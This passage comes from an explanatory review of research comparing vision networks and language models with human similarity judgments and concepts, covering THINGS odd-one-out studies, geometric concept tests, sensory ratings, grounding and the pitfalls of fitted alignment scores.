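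Reweighting brought back most of the missing clusters, so VGG already contained much of the relevant information but gave it too little weight. But the improvement shrank on new photographs, and weights fitted to one kind of thing usually failed on another. Weights fitted to fruit gave an R² of only 0.14 for animals, far worse than no reweighting. Peterson and colleagues also report R² values between 0.53 and 0.63 for weights fitted to five sets and tested on the sixth. These are hard to interpret, because the value for fruit (0.63) is higher than the one for weights fitted to fruit itself (0.53).

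A second experiment gives better evidence that the new weights capture something about how people think. A program sorted new photographs of the same six kinds into categories, using either the original or the reweighted features, and people had to learn the categories by trial and error. They did better with categories based on the reweighted features. Categories based on HOG and SIFT were much harder to learn.

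A network's training task also affects how well it matches people's similarity judgments. Four networks with different designs, all trained to classify the same 1.2 million photographs, matched people about equally well. BiGAN learned to generate images from the same photographs without their labels, and it matched people even less well than HOG and SIFT did. The classifiers' results fit the natural abstraction hypothesis, but BiGAN's do not. Since people chose the labels, the classifiers may have learned some of their human-like similarities from them. Muttenthaler and colleagues compared many more models and also found that training data and objective mattered more than model size.

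### A network as a participant

An R² doesn't show what a network and a person agree about. To find out, Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, treated a version of VGG as a participant in the THINGS odd-one-out experiments. The network's choices were very easy to generate, so they collected 20 million of them, compared with 4.7 million from people. They then used the same method, a relative of SPoSE, to find the dimensions behind each set of choices.

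Mahner and colleagues obtained 70 dimensions for the network and 68 for people. These totals depend heavily on the method, so the content of the dimensions is more informative. Raters looked at the photographs that scored highest on each dimension and judged whether the dimension was mainly semantic (about what things are), mainly visual (about how they look), a mixture of the two, or unclear. People's dimensions were mainly semantic, while the network's were mainly visual. The researchers found this visual bias in five networks, although it was smaller in CLIP, a model that learns to match pictures with captions.

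A network with a visual bias can still give many human-like answers. Shown two oranges and a hammer, a person may pick the hammer as the odd one out because it isn't a fruit, while a network may pick it because it isn't round and orange.

Mahner and colleagues also checked whether their labels for the network's dimensions were right. They located the parts of an image that raised a dimension's value, generated new images to push the value as high as possible, and altered existing photographs. The results largely confirmed the labels. On this evidence alone, the network seems to have dimensions that people can interpret and that resemble their own.

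Comparing the network's dimensions directly with the human ones revealed the differences. Both sets included, for example, a dimension for animals and one for string-like things, but the matching dimensions gave high values to partly different photographs. Overall, the two tables of similarities correlated at 0.55. It takes about 40 of the network's dimensions to account for 95% of what all of them jointly explain, so the agreement is spread over many dimensions.

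A label such as "animal" describes the photographs that score highest on a dimension, where the network and people are most likely to agree. It gives much less information about the photographs that score lower. Ordinary photographs are poor for finding disagreements there, because properties tend to occur together in them. Nearly everything with fur is an animal, so a dimension for fur would look much the same as one for animals. To tell them apart, researchers need images that separate the properties, such as pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another.

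### Monkeys, people and 200 networks

Some researchers have instead tested more abstract judgments. In *Artificial Neural Networks Reveal a Cognitive Continuum Toward Human Abstraction*, Wenjie, Henderson and colleagues (2025) compared over 200 networks with macaques, American adults and children, and the Tsimane', an indigenous people of the Bolivian Amazon. In three match-to-sample tasks, participants saw one image and then chose which of two others matched it. The tasks tested visual and semantic similarity, the regularity of shapes, and relations.

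As the task became more abstract, the choices of both the networks and the monkeys differed more from those of human adults. The abstract gives no figures, so it is unclear how much more. However, RSA showed that the networks' representations shared structure with those of all the human groups, which suggests that similar representations don't guarantee similar decisions. A second abstract of the work, *Neural Networks Reveal a Cognitive Continuum Toward Human Abstraction* (2025), reports that larger models sometimes had an advantage with shapes and relations, but that size could worsen the match with people's semantic structure.

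Li, Boni and colleagues (2026), whose team overlaps with the first, examined the shape task in more detail in *Continuity in geometric intuition between humans and monkeys*. They tried to predict each group's choices from three measures of how different two shapes are. Two came from an early and a late layer of CORnet, a network modelled on the primate visual system. The third came from a list of discrete properties, such as right angles and parallel sides. The late layer predicted choices in every group, with a weight of 3.77 for Tsimane' adults, 2.95 for preschool children and 0.76 for monkeys. The monkeys' weight was smaller partly because their choices were less consistent. The early layer had a negative weight in all three groups, so that kind of similarity did not help explain their choices.

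The list of properties also helped to predict the monkeys' choices, which is relevant to an older dispute. In a 2021 experiment, people found it easier to spot an odd shape among others when the shapes were regular, but baboons did not. *Relational Constraints On Neural Networks Reproduce Human Biases towards Abstract Geometric Regularity* (2023) recounts that a version of CORnet fitted the baboons better than the people, and that the experimenters concluded that only humans represent shapes symbolically. When Li and colleagues reanalysed those data with their three measures, the property list had a weight of 1.06 for adults from the Himba people of Namibia, 0.65 for preschool children and 0.62 for the baboons, which suggests that humans and baboons differ in degree.

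If one layer of a network predicts the choices of both people and monkeys, then some of its apparent alignment with humans is alignment with primates in general. The concepts that distinguish people from other primates may be the ones that depend on culture. Binxu Wang's *Visual Categorization* explains that monkeys can extend a rule such as "animate or inanimate" to new pictures but fail with culturally defined rules. In this respect, monkeys behave more like networks trained only on images than like humans, which fits the convergent abstraction hypothesis.

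### Forty-three concepts from geometry

The broadest test of abstract visual concepts uses drawings that Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues designed for the Mundurucu, an Amazonian people with little or no formal schooling. Each item has six images. Five illustrate a concept, such as parallel lines or a closed figure, and the participant has to find the one that doesn't. The test covers 43 concepts in seven classes, including Euclidean geometry, symmetry and topology (for instance, whether a figure has a hole).

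In *Computer Vision Models Show Human-Like Sensitivity to Geometric and Topological Concepts*, Wang and Varma tested eight models of three types on the items. Convolutional networks, such as VGG and ResNet, pass small filters over an image. Vision transformers can relate any part of the image to any other part. Vision-language models learn from images with captions. Each model's odd one out was the image with the lowest average cosine similarity to the other five. The table includes the best model of each type.

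| Participant or model | Correct | Training images |
|---|---|---|
| Western adults, 18–25 | 85.1% | – |
| Mundurucu adults and children | 65.3% | – |
| DINOv2 (transformer) | 48.9% | 142 million |
| ViT (transformer) | 46.7% | 14 million |
| ResNet-18 (convolutional) | 40.0% | 1.3 million |
| CLIP (vision-language) | 37.8% | 400 million |
| Western children, 3–6 | 37.7% | – |
| ALIGN (vision-language) | 24.4% | 700 million |
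| Chance | 16.7% | – |

The transformers did best, but their lead over ResNet-18 was only three or four items, because each model was tested on one item per concept. They were also trained on far more images than the convolutional networks. More data can't be the whole explanation, since the vision-language models were trained on the most data and did worst. Greater depth didn't help in *Alignment of CNN and Human Judgments of Geometric and Topological Concepts*, by Upadhyay, Marupudi and colleagues, where ResNet-18 slightly outscored four deeper ResNets.

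ResNet-18 was about as accurate as young children, who picked the right image 37.7% of the time. Upadhyay and colleagues concluded that the model was far behind the children, whose accuracy they gave as 62.8%. That figure seems to be the share of concepts on which the children did better than chance (27 out of 43).

Models and people both do best on Euclidean geometry and have trouble with geometrical transformations such as rotation. Across the seven classes, the transformers' scores correlate above 0.9 with the young children's, but only at 0.61 to 0.64 with those of Western adults. These correlations are rough because each is based on only seven data points, but they don't suggest that the transformers' geometry is close to an adult's.

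A follow-up, *Computer Vision Modeling of the Development of Geometric and Numerical Concepts* (Wang and Varma, 2025), tested a ResNet-50 after each round of training and compared its progress with data from 400 people aged 6 to 51. The people improved with age on all seven classes, while the network improved on four but hardly at all on symmetry, transformations or chiral figures, which differ from their mirror images.

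Part of the reason may be how engineers train these networks. The training program randomly flips photographs from left to right and keeps the label, because a dog is still a dog whichever way it faces. This helps a network recognize dogs, but it also encourages it to ignore the difference between a figure and its mirror image. In line with this, Upadhyay and colleagues found that ResNet-18's early layers handled transformations better than its late ones. This may not be the full explanation, since another convolutional network, VGG-19, got three of the four chiral items right.

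Training on captions may have a similar drawback. Wang and Varma suggest that captions teach a model little about properties that people rarely put into words, and the vision-language models were weaker on topology and transformations than on named shapes and distances. This may also explain why an earlier experiment, which used squares, rectangles and other four-sided figures, found CLIP quite human-like. In Mahner's comparison, models trained with captions had a smaller visual bias. Learning from language could therefore make a model more human-like in how it represents what things are, but do little for its understanding of geometry.

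A network could also score low on these items because the drawings look nothing like the photographs it learned from. But the Mundurucu had seen few such drawings either, and they got about two-thirds of the items right. Upadhyay and colleagues did not train their networks further on the task, so some of the concepts that seem to be missing may be present with too little weight to affect the answer, as the divisions between kinds of animal were in VGG.

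## Language models tested on human similarity judgments and concept ratings

Language models learn mostly from human writing, and some have never processed images or sound. This makes them a good test of how much human conceptual structure a learner can get from words alone.

Researchers can ask a language model the questions psychologists ask people, or compute similarities from the model's internal representations (activations). Asking works even with commercial models that outsiders can't inspect, but the answer may depend on how the question is worded. Using activations avoids that problem, but the researcher has to choose a layer and a way to combine the activations for several words.

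*Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models* (Du, Fu and colleagues, 2024) compared asking a model for similarity judgments with reading similarities from its activations, using 48 everyday objects. For Llama 3.1, a text-only model, the two sets of similarities correlated at 0.55 with each other, and both matched people's judgments about equally well (0.51 for asking, 0.49 for reading). For Qwen2-VL, which also takes images, the two sets correlated at only 0.38, and asking matched people's judgments much better than reading did (0.70 against 0.42). The Qwen2-VL comparison is a little unfair because the activations came only from the part of the model that processes images, while its answers draw on the whole model.

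### Colours, tones and rocks

In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) asked three OpenAI models, GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, to rate how similar pairs of sensations are. The models received only text, such as the frequency of a tone or the six-character code that web pages use for a colour. Each prompt also included three human ratings as examples, according to their 2023 preprint. The researchers averaged ten model ratings for each pair and correlated the averages with human data.

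| Sensation | Items | Best model | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch | 25 tones | GPT-4 | 0.92 |
| Loudness | 8 tones | GPT-3.5 | 0.89 |
| Colour | 14 colours | GPT-4 | 0.84 |
| Consonants | 16 speech sounds | GPT-4 | 0.57 |
| Taste | 10 flavours | GPT-3.5 | 0.54 |
| Timbre | 12 instruments | GPT-3.5 | 0.42 |

The score for consonants is better than it looks, because the human ratings had a reliability of only 0.63, compared with 0.95 for pitch.

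The three highest scores are for sensations that a number describes well, so a model could do fairly well just by treating nearby numbers as similar. But that rule doesn't explain why the models' ratings jumped for tones an octave apart, where one has twice the frequency of the other. Western listeners also hear such tones as especially alike. For colour, Marjieh and colleagues ruled out arithmetic on the codes by replacing them with ordinary colour names, and GPT-4 still reached 0.79. When they replaced each colour with words that people associate with it, the correlation fell to 0.53. *Large Language Models Estimate Fine‐Grained Human Color–Concept Associations* cites work that recovered the coordinates of colours from activations in the middle layers of language models given only colour words.

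GPT-4's training included images, but this doesn't seem to explain its results. Its lead over the other two models was no larger for colour (0.15) than for pitch (0.16). When it was given the colours themselves instead of their codes, its correlation with human judgments was slightly lower, at 0.77.

*Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space* (Sanders, Dickson and colleagues, 2025) used photographs of 360 rocks, which vary in more ways than colours or tones do. Several vision-language models rated the similarity of all 64,620 pairs from 1 to 9. The researchers used multidimensional scaling to turn each model's ratings into an eight-dimensional map, then rotated the map to fit a human one as closely as possible. Unlike RSA, this shows which dimensions agree. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, the agreement was 0.93 for lightness, 0.91 for shininess and 0.86 for grain size, but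 only 0.32 for whether a rock is reddish or greenish. The figure for hue rose to 0.80 when the researchers allowed GPT-4o's map ten dimensions before rotating it, so the model's ratings did contain the colour information.

They then used the maps in an exemplar model to predict how people who had learned ten categories of rock would classify 120 photographs. In this standard theory, people classify a new item by comparing it with remembered examples. Similarity falls exponentially with distance on the map, and the chance of choosing a category is its share of the total similarity. If a rock is 1 unit from the only example of category A and 2 units from the only example of category B, the similarities are e⁻¹ = 0.37 and e⁻² = 0.14, and the chance of choosing A is 0.37/(0.37 + 0.14), or about 73%.

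With GPT-4o's map, this theory accounted for 89.5% of the variation in people's choices, compared with 83.5% for the map made from human ratings. Sanders and colleagues suggest that the model supplies a cleaner version of human perception. A simpler explanation is that the human map was rough because most pairs of rocks had only one or two human ratings. Adding five more rated properties of the rocks almost closed the gap (92.8% against 92.1%). Qwen2.5-VL's map accounted for only 75.7% of the variation, even though the model matched the human dimensions slightly better than GPT-4o on average.

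Results with other images are less impressive. In *Human and machine perception of material similarities*, GPT-4o agreed with 47% of human choices among triplets of materials, where chance is 33%. Unlike GPT-4o, people saw the translucent materials as similar to one another. Commercial models recognized objects very well but were bad at comparing line lengths or unfamiliar shapes, according to the University of Auckland's *Blindspots in AI vision revealed in study* (2026).

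### 4.7 million odd-one-out choices

The largest comparison of this kind is the main experiment by Du and colleagues. They gave two older models the same 4.7 million THINGS triplets that people had judged. ChatGPT-3.5 received each object's name and a dictionary-style definition, while Google's Gemini Pro Vision received photographs. They then applied SPoSE, the method that finds nameable dimensions behind odd-one-out choices, to each model's answers.

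| | ChatGPT-3.5 (text) | Gemini Pro Vision (images) | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own new choices that the dimensions predict | 56.7% | 63.4% | 64.1% |
| Ceiling for that prediction | 65.1% | 73.8% | 67.2% |
| Objects that the dimensions put in the right category | 83.4% | 78.3% | 87.1% |
| Dimensions with a close human match | 31 of 66 | 42 of 66 | – |
| Dimensions needed per object | 3–8 | 2–10 | 7–13 |

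The 63.4% for Gemini in the first row measures how well its dimensions predict Gemini's own choices, not its agreement with people. All three have 66 dimensions because Du and colleagues kept 66 for each model to match the human set, although they also found that further dimensions added almost nothing.

People and both models had dimensions for animals, food, electronics and transport, but only people had dimensions for particular colours and for several shapes. The 66 human labels listed in *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* include white, red, black and orange, as well as "tubular" and "spherical or voluminous". The models had narrower categories instead, such as vegetables, headwear, livestock and frozen treats. People mostly treated vegetables as food when making their choices, even though they know what a vegetable is.

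When a model and a person disagreed, they had often relied on different dimensions. A person might pair two objects because both are red, while ChatGPT-3.5 might pair two because both are protective. This is the opposite of VGG's visual bias. Gemini, which was trained on both text and images, came closer to people than ChatGPT-3.5 did. It had dimensions for roundness, graininess and crowded scenes, but none for single colours.

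Some of ChatGPT-3.5's neglect of colour comes from the experiment's design. People saw a photograph of a particular red object, while the model read a definition that might not mention colour. Du and colleagues report that the language model's choices became more human-like when it was given descriptions of the actual photographs, or when prompts directed its attention to a property such as redness. At least part of the difference therefore comes from the model's input and what it attends to, and the concept itself may be intact.

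Du and colleagues compared choices directly by having people and models judge every triplet of the 48 objects. ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini matched the human similarities better than models trained only on images did. The scores of 0.51 for Llama 3.1 and 0.70 for Qwen2-VL come from the same test, and both are well short of full agreement with people. In a smaller comparison on 2,171 triplets, GPT-4 also differed noticeably from people.

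### Concepts inferred from descriptions

Ningyu Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, probed concepts with descriptions because single words can be ambiguous. "Bat", for example, could mean an animal or a piece of sports equipment. They gave a model several examples of a description followed by the word it defines, then a new description, such as "Earth's natural satellite", and had the model supply the word. They treated the activations from which the model produces that word as its representation of the concept. They used only base models, which are trained to predict text but not further trained to follow instructions or please users.

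Llama 3 70B produced exactly the right word for 79.5% of the THINGS concepts when given one example, and for 89.5% when given 24. To check whether the model was just looking up answers, the researchers included a false example that paired the description being tested with a meaningless label. When this was the only example, the model copied the label. As they added correct examples of other concepts, it copied the label less often and gave the right word more often.

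The similarities among the concepts also became stable as the number of examples grew. The table of similarities produced with one example had a correlation of 0.80 with the table produced with 120 examples, and the correlation rose to 0.97 with 24 examples. Across 67 models, those that were good at the task had similar tables, while the poor models' tables differed from theirs and from each other.

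Ningyu Xu and colleagues then tested how well this structure predicts human judgments. On SimLex-999, a standard set of word pairs that people have rated for similarity, the model's similarities had a correlation of 0.78 with the human ratings, against 0.46 for FastText, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector. Assigning each THINGS object to the category with the nearest average representation gave the right category for 90.6% of them. The model's representations also predicted how people rated members of a category on particular properties, such as the speed or size of animals. The correlation was above 0.5 for 48 of 52 combinations of category and property, and the median was 0.82. The weakest correlation was for the age associated with items of clothing.

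On the THINGS triplets, however, the representations matched only 52.4% of human choices, a little over halfway from chance to the noise ceiling. An older method that has a separate vector for each sense of a word did nearly as well, at 49.7%. The errors were most common where people had relied on colour or texture. Asking ChatGPT-3.5 and reading Llama's activations are quite different methods, but both show this weakness.

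### Grounding

These gaps are relevant to an old dispute in philosophy and psychology about grounding, the connection between a concept and sensory and bodily experience of the world. On one view, nobody can fully have the concept "flower" without having seen, smelled or touched a flower. According to another, conceptual role semantics, a concept's meaning lies in its relations to other concepts, which a learner could pick up from language.

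People who have been blind from birth know a good deal about how colours relate to one another, which they must have learned largely from language. But Ningyu Xu and colleagues point out that blind people's knowledge of the colours of objects differs markedly from that of sighted people, and that they acquire it mainly by inference.

In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Qihui Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM and Gemini to rate about 4,442 words on 18 dimensions for which human ratings already existed. Seven dimensions, such as how pleasant, exciting or concrete a thing is, are not tied to a particular sense or movement. Six measure how strongly people experience the thing through sight, hearing, touch, taste, smell or sensations inside the body, and five measure how much they experience it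 through actions of the legs, hands, mouth, torso or head.

The researchers measured how closely each model agreed with individual people and compared that with how closely people agreed with each other. They counted the cases in which they found no evidence that the model's agreement was lower.

| Kind of dimension | All four models | GPT-4 alone |
|---|---|---|
| Not tied to a sense or movement | 16 of 28 | 7 of 7 |
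| Sensory | 4 of 24 | 4 of 6 |
| Motor | 2 of 20 | 2 of 5 |

On some dimensions, GPT-4's ratings agreed with individual people's ratings more than those people's ratings agreed with each other. A good estimate of the average rating would do the same, so this result is less remarkable than it sounds.

The overall pattern is clear, but the size of the gaps between the three kinds of dimension depends on the model. In an RSA comparison of whole sets of dimensions, the OpenAI models scored only about 0.02 lower on sensory dimensions than on non-sensorimotor ones, and about 0.21 lower on motor ones. The Google models scored more than 0.2 lower on both. The phrase "not sensorimotor" in the paper's title is therefore too strong for GPT-4, although GPT-4 is not a text-only model. *Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings* (2025) similarly found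 that larger OpenAI models were closer to people, but GPT-4o overestimated how much people experience things through hearing, touch and internal sensations.

GPT-4 and Gemini were trained on images as well as text, so Qihui Xu and colleagues tested whether this had made them more human-like. They measured how closely each dimension was related to visual experience in the human ratings. The link was strong for how easily people can imagine a thing (0.69) and almost absent for taste (0.01). The strength of this link explained 70% of the variation between dimensions in how much GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5, and 26% of the variation in how much Gemini improved on PaLM.

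This suggests that images help, but the models also differ in size and text training, and other results in the same paper point to those differences. On taste, GPT-3.5's agreement with individual people fell 2.79 standard deviations short of the human standard, while GPT-4's fell only 0.05 short. GPT-4 could hardly have learned much about taste from images. Gemini was also trained on images, yet it fell 5.03 standard deviations short. Marjieh's finding that GPT-4 improved as much on pitch as on colour also suggests that better text training explains much of the difference.

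Qihui Xu and colleagues suggest two possible reasons why models have the most trouble with movements: people seldom describe them in writing, or knowledge of movement depends more on having a body. More detailed text would help only if the first explanation is correct, and their data don't show which is right. Adding vision alone may not be enough either. In *Vision-language models (VLMs), explained (pt. 2)*, Trott notes that most such models have one sense and use it passively, matching images to text without exploring anything. In their commentary *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025) take the view that human concepts draw on both language and bodily experience. If so, the useful question is how much each contributes to which part of a concept.

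### Does the structure hold across tasks?

If a person has a single concept of a crocodile, different ways of measuring it should give similar results. Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models*, using 15 reptiles and amphibians and 15 tools. They estimated the similarities among the 30 concepts from lists of features, from choices about which of two words is closer to a third, and from ratings of how similar pairs are. Although the features came from Dutch speakers in Belgium and the other answers from Americans, the three sets of human estimates agreed well, with one accounting for 72% to 96% of the variation in another.

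GPT-3 did the same three tasks. The maps from its features and its choices agreed at 72%, as well as the least similar human maps did. Its ratings of pairs matched less well, accounting for less than half of the variation in its other two maps and between 14% and 51% of the variation in the human maps. Suresh and colleagues conclude that people have a stable conceptual core that such models lack, because a language model computes the meaning of each word afresh from the surrounding text. The results also fit a narrower conclusion, that GPT-3 was bad at using a seven-point scale. Because the items were all reptiles or tools, much of the agreement among the human maps may reflect the obvious division between the two groups.

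Prompting models to reason step by step brought them closer to people, but it made only some of them more consistent across tasks, and none approached the human level. Later evidence is mixed. The 0.97 that Ningyu Xu and colleagues found shows that Llama 3 has an internal structure that is stable across different examples of one task, which is easier to achieve than stability across tasks. They also warn that a model doesn't necessarily use this structure when it generates ordinary text. That would help explain why Llama 3.1's answers and activations correlated at only 0.55 in Du's comparison. So later models seem to have something like a stable core, at least when a task brings it out, but it's less clear that all their answers depend on it.

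A related problem appears with figurative language. In *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (Bollepally, Yamauchi and colleagues, 2026), 211 students and several models rated 240 sentences on 40 questions, such as whether a sentence is sarcastic or concerning. Half the sentences were sensible examples of six kinds of language, including idioms, sarcasm and Gen Z slang ("This food is gas"). The rest were altered versions, such as "The gas is food".

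The researchers first averaged the ratings for each kind of sentence and correlated the models' averages with people's. They then used RSA to test whether models and people found the same individual sentences similar. For the sensible sentences, GPT-4's correlations with people dropped modestly, from roughly 0.60 to 0.90 on the averages to 0.50 to 0.85 on the similarities. Llama 3.2, a much smaller model, fell to between 0.10 and 0.35 on the similarities for most kinds of sentence and to nearly zero for sarcasm. Newer and larger versions of Google's Gemma did no better on the similarities than the 9-billion-parameter version.

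Some drop is expected because averaging hides errors. A model that gave every sarcastic sentence the same ratings could match the human average for sarcasm perfectly without capturing any differences between those sentences. But random halves of the human group agreed on the similarities at 0.75 or better, so people shared a structure that the models could have matched. A good match on average ratings, which many comparisons report, is therefore weak evidence that a model organizes individual items as people do.

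### Repeating what people wrote

At least some of these results cannot be explained by models having memorized the test data, the simplest form of the objection that they only repeat what they have read about human judgments. Marjieh and colleagues collected the ratings for pitch and consonants themselves, so no model could have seen them. When they shifted each tone by a tenth of a semitone, so that it no longer matched any frequency in a standard table of notes, GPT-4's correlation with people rose slightly, to 0.95. Memorization is harder to rule out for older public data such as SimLex-999. But a model that had memorized the THINGS choices would presumably have reproduced people's preference for colour, which ChatGPT-3.5 did not.

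A subtler version of the objection is that the models apply what people have written about perception. Asked to explain its ratings of tones an octave apart, GPT-4 mentioned the octave in 10 of 13 cases, as a music textbook would. Some prompts invite this, such as when Qihui Xu and colleagues asked the models how exciting "human beings think each word is". A model could answer that correctly from knowledge about people without organizing its own processing the way people do. Experiments that read the activations of base models are less open to this objection, because nobody asks the model to predict a person's opinion.

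Even then, the concepts come from human text, and GPT-4's colour names show how closely a model can follow that text. Russian has separate basic words for dark blue (*siniy*) and light blue (*goluboy*). GPT-4 made the same distinction when prompted in Russian, though it put the boundary in a somewhat different place. It received the same 330 colour codes in each language, so the distinction must come from how speakers of each language use their words.

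Language models learn from human writing, so their agreement with people is not independent evidence that the two converge on the same structure. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) cites Du's results as evidence of such convergence, and Du and colleagues themselves suggest a convergence that goes beyond similarities in the data. Agreement among dozens of language models adds little support, since they learned from similar text. SimCLR, a network that learns from images without labels or captions, would provide more independent evidence, but Du and colleagues found hardly any dimensions in it that reflect what things are.

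Some of the structure in the text must come from the real world it describes. In *Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space*, people's similarity judgments of images agreed with their judgments of language, and models based on language models predicted these judgments best. Human descriptions evidently preserve much of the structure that people see. But these experiments can't separate the structure that any learner would find in the world from the structure that people add.

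The natural abstraction hypothesis requires that learners reach the same concepts independently, and language models can't provide evidence of this because they are trained on human text. Alignment by default requires only that an AI have human concepts in a usable form, even if it learned them from people.

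## What a similarity score can and cannot show

Comparisons between models and people usually produce a single number, such as a correlation with human ratings or the share of odd-one-out choices that match. That number's meaning depends on what people had in mind when comparing the items, how far the researchers adjusted the model, and whose answers they used. Even when the comparison is fair, the score doesn't show which items the model gets wrong.

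### Similar in what respect?

In 1972 the philosopher Nelson Goodman argued that calling two things similar means almost nothing unless we specify in what respect. At an airport, a bystander might group suitcases by shape and colour, a pilot by weight and a passenger by destination. Counting shared properties doesn't solve the problem. Suppose we compare a cat, a dog, a car and a bus, and any set of them counts as a property, such as "being a cat, a dog or a bus". Every pair then shares exactly four properties, so the cat is as similar to the bus as it is to the dog. Someone has to decide which properties matter, and on Goodman's view that decision fully explains why two things count as similar.

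Medin, Goldstone and Gentner, in *Respects for Similarity*, accept that similarity is flexible but reply that it changes systematically. People judge a snake and a raccoon to be much more alike when they think of both as pets. Novices group physics problems by their surface features, and experts by the principles needed to solve them. A five-year-old asked why a cloud is like a sponge typically answers that both are round and fluffy, while an adult answers that both hold water and give it back. Researchers can measure such shifts if they follow rules.

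Nosofsky (1989), in *Further tests of an exemplar-similarity approach to relating identification and categorization*, measured them with 16 semicircles that came in four sizes, each with a line drawn at one of four angles. One group of students tried to identify each figure after a glimpse of 150 milliseconds. Their confusions gave Nosofsky a two-dimensional map, with size on one axis and angle on the other. Other groups then learned to sort the same figures into two categories, with a different rule for each group. To predict their answers, Nosofsky kept the map fixed and estimated three numbers for each rule. Two of them measured how sharply similarity falls with distance and whether people favoured one category. The third set how much each axis counted:

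d = √[w·(difference in angle)² + (1 − w)·(difference in size)²]

Here d is the distance between two figures and w is the weight on angle. If two figures lie 1 unit apart in angle and 2 in size, their distance is 1.03 for someone who attends mostly to angle (w = 0.98) and 1.92 for someone who attends mostly to size (w = 0.10).

| What the rule depended on | Weight on angle | Variation explained with equal weights | Variation explained with fitted weights |
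|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 0.10 | 97.0% | 99.4% |
| Angle | 0.98 | 86.4% | 99.6% |
| Angle, with exceptions | 0.81 | 85.0% | 98.4% |
| A combination of both | 0.80 | 83.1% | 95.2% |

The results support a compromise in which the map stays the same and the context sets the weights. But Nosofsky analysed only students who had learned their task well (41 of 83 in the angle condition), and he estimated the weights from the same answers they were meant to explain. It is also easy to guess which of two known dimensions a task will favour, whereas nobody knows in advance which dimensions are relevant for photographs.

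Born and colleagues tried to learn such weights for photographs. In the experiment they drew on, people saw one image surrounded by eight others and picked the two most similar to it. The researchers turned each answer into odd-one-out questions. If someone picked a dog and a horse-drawn cart as most similar to a deer, but not a canoe, then the canoe was the odd one out among the dog, cart and canoe in the context of the deer. A small network used the context image to weight the directions in a vision model's representation.

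Without the deer, the model removed the dog, because the cart and the canoe are both vehicles, but with the deer it removed the canoe, as people had. Across six versions of three vision models, accuracy was about 7 to 10 percentage points higher when the model used the context than when it learned from the same human choices but ignored the context. For the original version of SigLIP, for example, accuracy rose from 58.2% to 68.2%.

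Some of this gain probably comes from how the questions were built. The "right" answer is the image that the participant did not match with the deer, although nobody was choosing an odd one out. Only the context-sensitive model received the deer. An ordinary model with fixed points might also do well if it picked whichever image was least like the deer, but Born and colleagues do not report that comparison. The experiment shows that a model can score lower because it lacks information that people had. It is weaker evidence that people's representations shift with context.

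### When fitting makes models hard to tell apart

Researchers often adjust a model before they score it. They fit a matrix that stretches and mixes the model's dimensions until its similarities predict people's choices as well as possible, and then test it on new images. For a model with 1,024 dimensions, the matrix contains more than a million adjustable numbers. A model might therefore rank first because it adapts easily, even if another model matched people's choices better before the adjustment.

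Nobody knows which model is most like people, so Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, created artificial data for which they did know the answer. They fitted 20 vision models to 4.5 million human odd-one-out choices from THINGS. They then used one of the fitted models to generate new choices, with enough randomness to make them as inconsistent as people's. They reset all 20 models, including the source, to their original state, fitted them to the artificial choices, and compared how well they predicted further choices about images not used in the fitting. If the method works, the source should predict best. Each model was the source 30 times, which made 600 tests for each dataset size.

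Guessing would identify the source 5% of the time. With a few thousand choices to learn from, the method succeeded in less than 20% of contests, and with 100,000 it succeeded in less than half. Even with 4.2 million choices, nearly as many as in the whole THINGS collection, its success rate stayed below 80%. When Avitan and Golan added ten more models, the success rate levelled off near 70%.

The mistakes followed a pattern. One version of CLIP often ranked first on choices that another model had generated. Four of the 20 models had an average rank worse than second on their own choices. Reducing every model to 500 dimensions, so that all the matrices were the same size, didn't help. Even on the simpler question of whether the source was a convolutional network or a transformer, the method was right only 70.3% of the time.

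The main reason seems to be that fitting pulls all the models towards the same human-like arrangement of objects. The models that had to change most were the hardest to identify afterwards. The accuracies of the 20 models on real human choices show how the differences shrink:

| Adjustment | Adjustable numbers (for 1,024 dimensions) | Lowest | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 36.9% | 43.2% | 53.7% |
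| One weight per dimension | 1,024 | 39.9% | 49.4% | 55.8% |
| Full matrix | 1,048,576 | 50.7% | 55.5% | 59.6% |

The adjustment also changes how the models rank. Before any adjustment, a large vision transformer trained to classify images was about six points ahead of CLIP (53.7% against 47.8%). With the full matrix, the two were nearly level (59.3% and 59.6%). SimCLR, which was trained without labels, rose from 17th place to fifth.

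Avitan and Golan describe a trade-off in which more freedom in fitting improves the prediction of human choices but makes it harder to identify the source of those choices. Comparing models without adjustment, however, can underrate a model that contains the right distinctions but gives them too little weight, as VGG did with the major kinds of animal. Free fitting therefore makes sense when the only goal is to predict people's choices, though a small lead between fitted models may not show which one is organized more like a person.

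A high fitted score shows that a model contains information about human similarity in a form that a matrix can extract, but not that the model arranges objects that way without the fitting. Similar fitted scores from very different networks are also poor evidence for the natural abstraction hypothesis, because the fitting may have created much of the agreement.

The exact success rates apply only to these models and this task, and confusing two nearly identical models would do little harm. But whole families of models were also hard to tell apart, which suggests that nearly identical models are not the only cause of the errors. Real comparisons are also harder than the simulated ones in one important way, because the human mind, the true source of the data, is never among the candidates.

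### Whose similarity judgments?

So far "human" has mostly meant the average of many people. In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023) examined how much variation between people that average hides. They recruited 1,799 Americans and gave each one a target, either an animal or a politician. Someone whose target was "finch" answered 36 questions, twice each, such as whether a whale or a penguin is more similar to a finch. Participants' two answers to the same question matched 88% of the time.

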